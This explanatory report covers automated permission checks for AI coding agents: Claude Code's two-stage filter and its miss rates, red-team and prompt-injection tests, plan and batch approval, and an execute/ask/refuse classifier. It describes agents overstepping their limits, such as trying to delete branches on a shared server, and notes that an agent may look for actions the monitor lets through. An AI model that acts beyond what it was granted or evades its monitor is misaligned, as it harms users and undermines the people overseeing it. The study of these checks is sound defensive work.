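Claude Code's automated check lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without further review. A fast filter checks all other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, and a slower model reconsiders only those the filter flags. Anthropic tested the filter and the slower model on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

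| | Harmless actions blocked | Cases of going too far that it missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the check far less intrusive but also less safe. It reduces the number of harmless actions blocked from 850 to 40 in every 10,000, but it lets through about one in nine of the overreaching actions that the filter had correctly flagged.

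A designer could send the actions the filter flags to a person instead. That person would have to refuse about 89% of the overreaching actions, mixed in with hundreds of harmless ones, to match the second stage. The volunteers in Yan's experiment refused about 60% of overreach in a much shorter session, and Anthropic's paid testers did far worse. A careful expert might beat the second stage, but probably couldn't keep that up for 850 requests.

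In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The review made a similar mistake in the online shopping case, when it treated a list of sizes as the shopper's choice. The agent's own explanations can't influence the check, because Anthropic shows it only the user's messages and the agent's actions.

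Outside testing has since improved the check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it for two weeks, and Anthropic then gave it more information, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the check caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

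In another test, which Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs attacked each model 720 times with instructions hidden in web pages and other material that an agent reads. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models running with the check. This is weak evidence about the check, because Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks without it. The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with no review and 5.8% with OpenAI's automated review, so the review stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has updated its review since then.

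Automated checks also prevent many interruptions. In *Running auto mode in production*, a post on Anthropic's blog, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with an automated check than under the previous default. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one blocked action. Before the check existed, an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had built a similar tool that approved 90% of actions automatically and sent the sensitive ones to a person.

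These companies still keep people involved where mistakes would be serious. An engineer at Gusto manually approves each action when working on live infrastructure. Managers and engineers at the other two companies don't let Claude contact other people without approval. This division seems sensible, because a message can't be unsent and an automated check is unlikely to detect what would embarrass a colleague.

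### Approving plans and batches

Approving a whole plan can replace many separate requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* notes that a single instruction to rewrite a login system can lead to dozens of permission prompts in Claude Code. If the user spent ten seconds on each of 40 prompts, they would take nearly seven minutes, more than twice as long as a three-minute read of the plan. Claude Code users also seem to push back on plans far more often than on single commands.

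However, the agent may later do something that isn't in the plan, so each action still needs to be checked against it. The plan's wording matters because automated checks tend to treat a vague agreement as covering more than it does. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete copies on a shared server, when the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. A plan that named the branches would have made that mistake less likely. For anything that can't be undone, the plan should probably name the exact target or leave the step for a separate request.

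Batching shows the reviewer several requests at once, which reduces interruptions but not necessarily reading time. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that useful questions aren't tiring just because they are long. When annotators compared conversations with the same number of questions, they found the one whose questions were less useful more tiring 74% of the time. The number of words in the questions predicted their choice only 57% of the time, little better than chance. However, the conversations were similar in length, so the study could have missed the effect of a very long message. A batch of permission requests should still require a separate answer for each item, so that the reviewer can't approve a dangerous request and nine routine ones with a single answer.

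### Deciding whether to execute, ask or refuse

Most automated checks either allow an action or block it, but some actions are fine only if the user wants them. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to choose whether to execute an action, ask the user, or refuse. Its input is the task, the agent's earlier steps, the proposed action and, in some cases, a short description of how cautious the user is. To get realistic examples, the researchers had agents work with nine real business applications, including email, medical records and password storage. Two language models labelled the actions, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set.

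Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from earlier in 2026, chose correctly about 70% to 73% of the time, less often than the small trained model. Models that rarely asked the user also tended not to ask when they should have. DeepSeek-V3, for example, asked about only 3.7% of the actions it should have executed without asking, but it went ahead with more than 57% of those it should have asked about.

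The trained model has an adjustable threshold. If it doesn't think refusal is the most likely correct response, the software calculates

q = P(execute) / [P(execute) + P(ask)]

and carries out the action if q reaches the threshold. Suppose the model gives 60% to executing, 20% to asking and 20% to refusing. Then q is 0.75, so the action goes ahead at a threshold of 0.7, but the user gets a request at 0.8. A hospital could set a high threshold for changes to medical records, while someone working on private notes could set a low one. Changing the threshold never turns a refusal into an action.

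This threshold balances interruptions against risk, as a charge for asking is supposed to do. But the agent that proposes the action doesn't decide whether to ask, and it loses nothing when the software asks, so it has no new reason to avoid requests. It may still look for an action that the filter will let through.

The test results don't show how many requests such a filter would send in ordinary use. About a third of the actions in the test required asking permission, far more than in most real work. Suppose only 100 actions in 10,000 require it, and the filter asks about all of them and 5% of the rest. The reviewer would get 595 requests, 495 of them unnecessary. Lowering the threshold would remove many of those, but the agent would then carry out some of the 100 without asking.
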